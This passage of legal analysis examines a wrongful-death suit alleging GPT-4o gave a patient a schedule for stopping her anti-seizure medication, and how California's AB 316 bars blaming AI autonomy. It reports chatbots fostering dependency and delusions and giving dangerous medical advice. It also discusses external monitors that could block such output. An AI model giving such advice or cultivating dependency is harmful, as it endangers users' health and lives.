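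Lawyers in other ChatGPT suits usually argue that the harm came from OpenAI's deliberate design choices, which is nearly the opposite of arguing that OpenAI could not control its product. In the suit by Allan Brooks, who developed delusions, Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) calls the harm "the predictable result of Defendants’ deliberate design choices" and says it was not a glitch. Schenk has also taken this position. In January 2026 his firm sued OpenAI on behalf of Darian DeCruise, a student who had developed psychosis, and he told Ars Technica that OpenAI had purposefully designed GPT-4o to foster dependency.

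The two accounts can both be true, since a company can deliberately make a chatbot warm and fail to foresee the effects. But deliberate choice is the more useful theory for punitive damages, because jurors are more likely to punish a company that could have prevented the danger and decided not to than one that tried and failed. The claim that OpenAI could not control the model supports punitive damages only if OpenAI knew how dangerous the uncontrolled model was and sold it anyway.

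### AB 316

California's AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the system for acting autonomously. The law added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code on January 1, 2026.

Without AB 316, OpenAI might have tried to argue that the model's reply was an independent event that broke the causal link between the company and the death.

AB 316 leaves most other defenses available. OpenAI can still present evidence on whether the taper killed Wan, whether the company could have foreseen the harm, and how much of the fault belongs to other people. The law also doesn't make AI companies automatically liable, so the parents still have to prove every element of their claims.

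Banned and permitted arguments could be hard to separate because both depend partly on the model's unpredictability. OpenAI clearly can't argue that "the model did it, so we aren't responsible," but it should be allowed to argue that "we tested the model carefully and had no reason to expect this reply," since that is about foreseeability. The judge may need to tell jurors that they can use testimony about the model's unpredictability to decide whether OpenAI was careful, but can't treat GPT-4o as a separate responsible party.

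The timing helps Wan's parents because all of the advice about lamotrigine came after AB 316 took effect. Adam Raine and Sam Nelson died before then, in 2025, so OpenAI has more room to argue that the law doesn't apply to their families' suits. OpenAI could also argue that the law doesn't apply to its decisions in 2024, but AB 316 regulates what a defendant can argue in court, and Wan's parents sued almost ten months after it took effect.

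### Would a firm rule have worked?

The lawyers' slogan about control could weaken one of their other arguments. They say that OpenAI should have restricted medical advice as firmly as it restricted copying copyrighted text. If OpenAI couldn't control GPT-4o, a firmer rule might have failed too, and the company could argue that the missing rule made no difference. AB 316 wouldn't bar that argument, because the argument is about causation. It would sound bad coming from OpenAI, though, since it relies on the family's claim that the company couldn't control its product.

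The parents can reduce the conflict by arguing that OpenAI should have enforced the rule from outside the model. The monitoring described in the Raine complaint could also flag messages for human review, according to Bloomberg Government. A separate program that detected a plan to stop taking an anti-seizure drug could have blocked the schedule even if GPT-4o had written it.

Such a program would also make mistakes. It might block a patient who was following her neurologist's taper, or miss a schedule shared in pieces over several days. But Wan discussed the taper for more than three weeks, so the program would have had many chances to catch the problem even if it sometimes failed.

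The parents would do better to argue that OpenAI couldn't rely on GPT-4o to follow its rules, knew this, and sold it to patients without an adequate outside check. This argument is less dramatic than saying OpenAI raced to release a product it couldn't control, but it doesn't depend on what happened in the week before Google's conference, and it is consistent with their claim that a safeguard could have saved their daughter.
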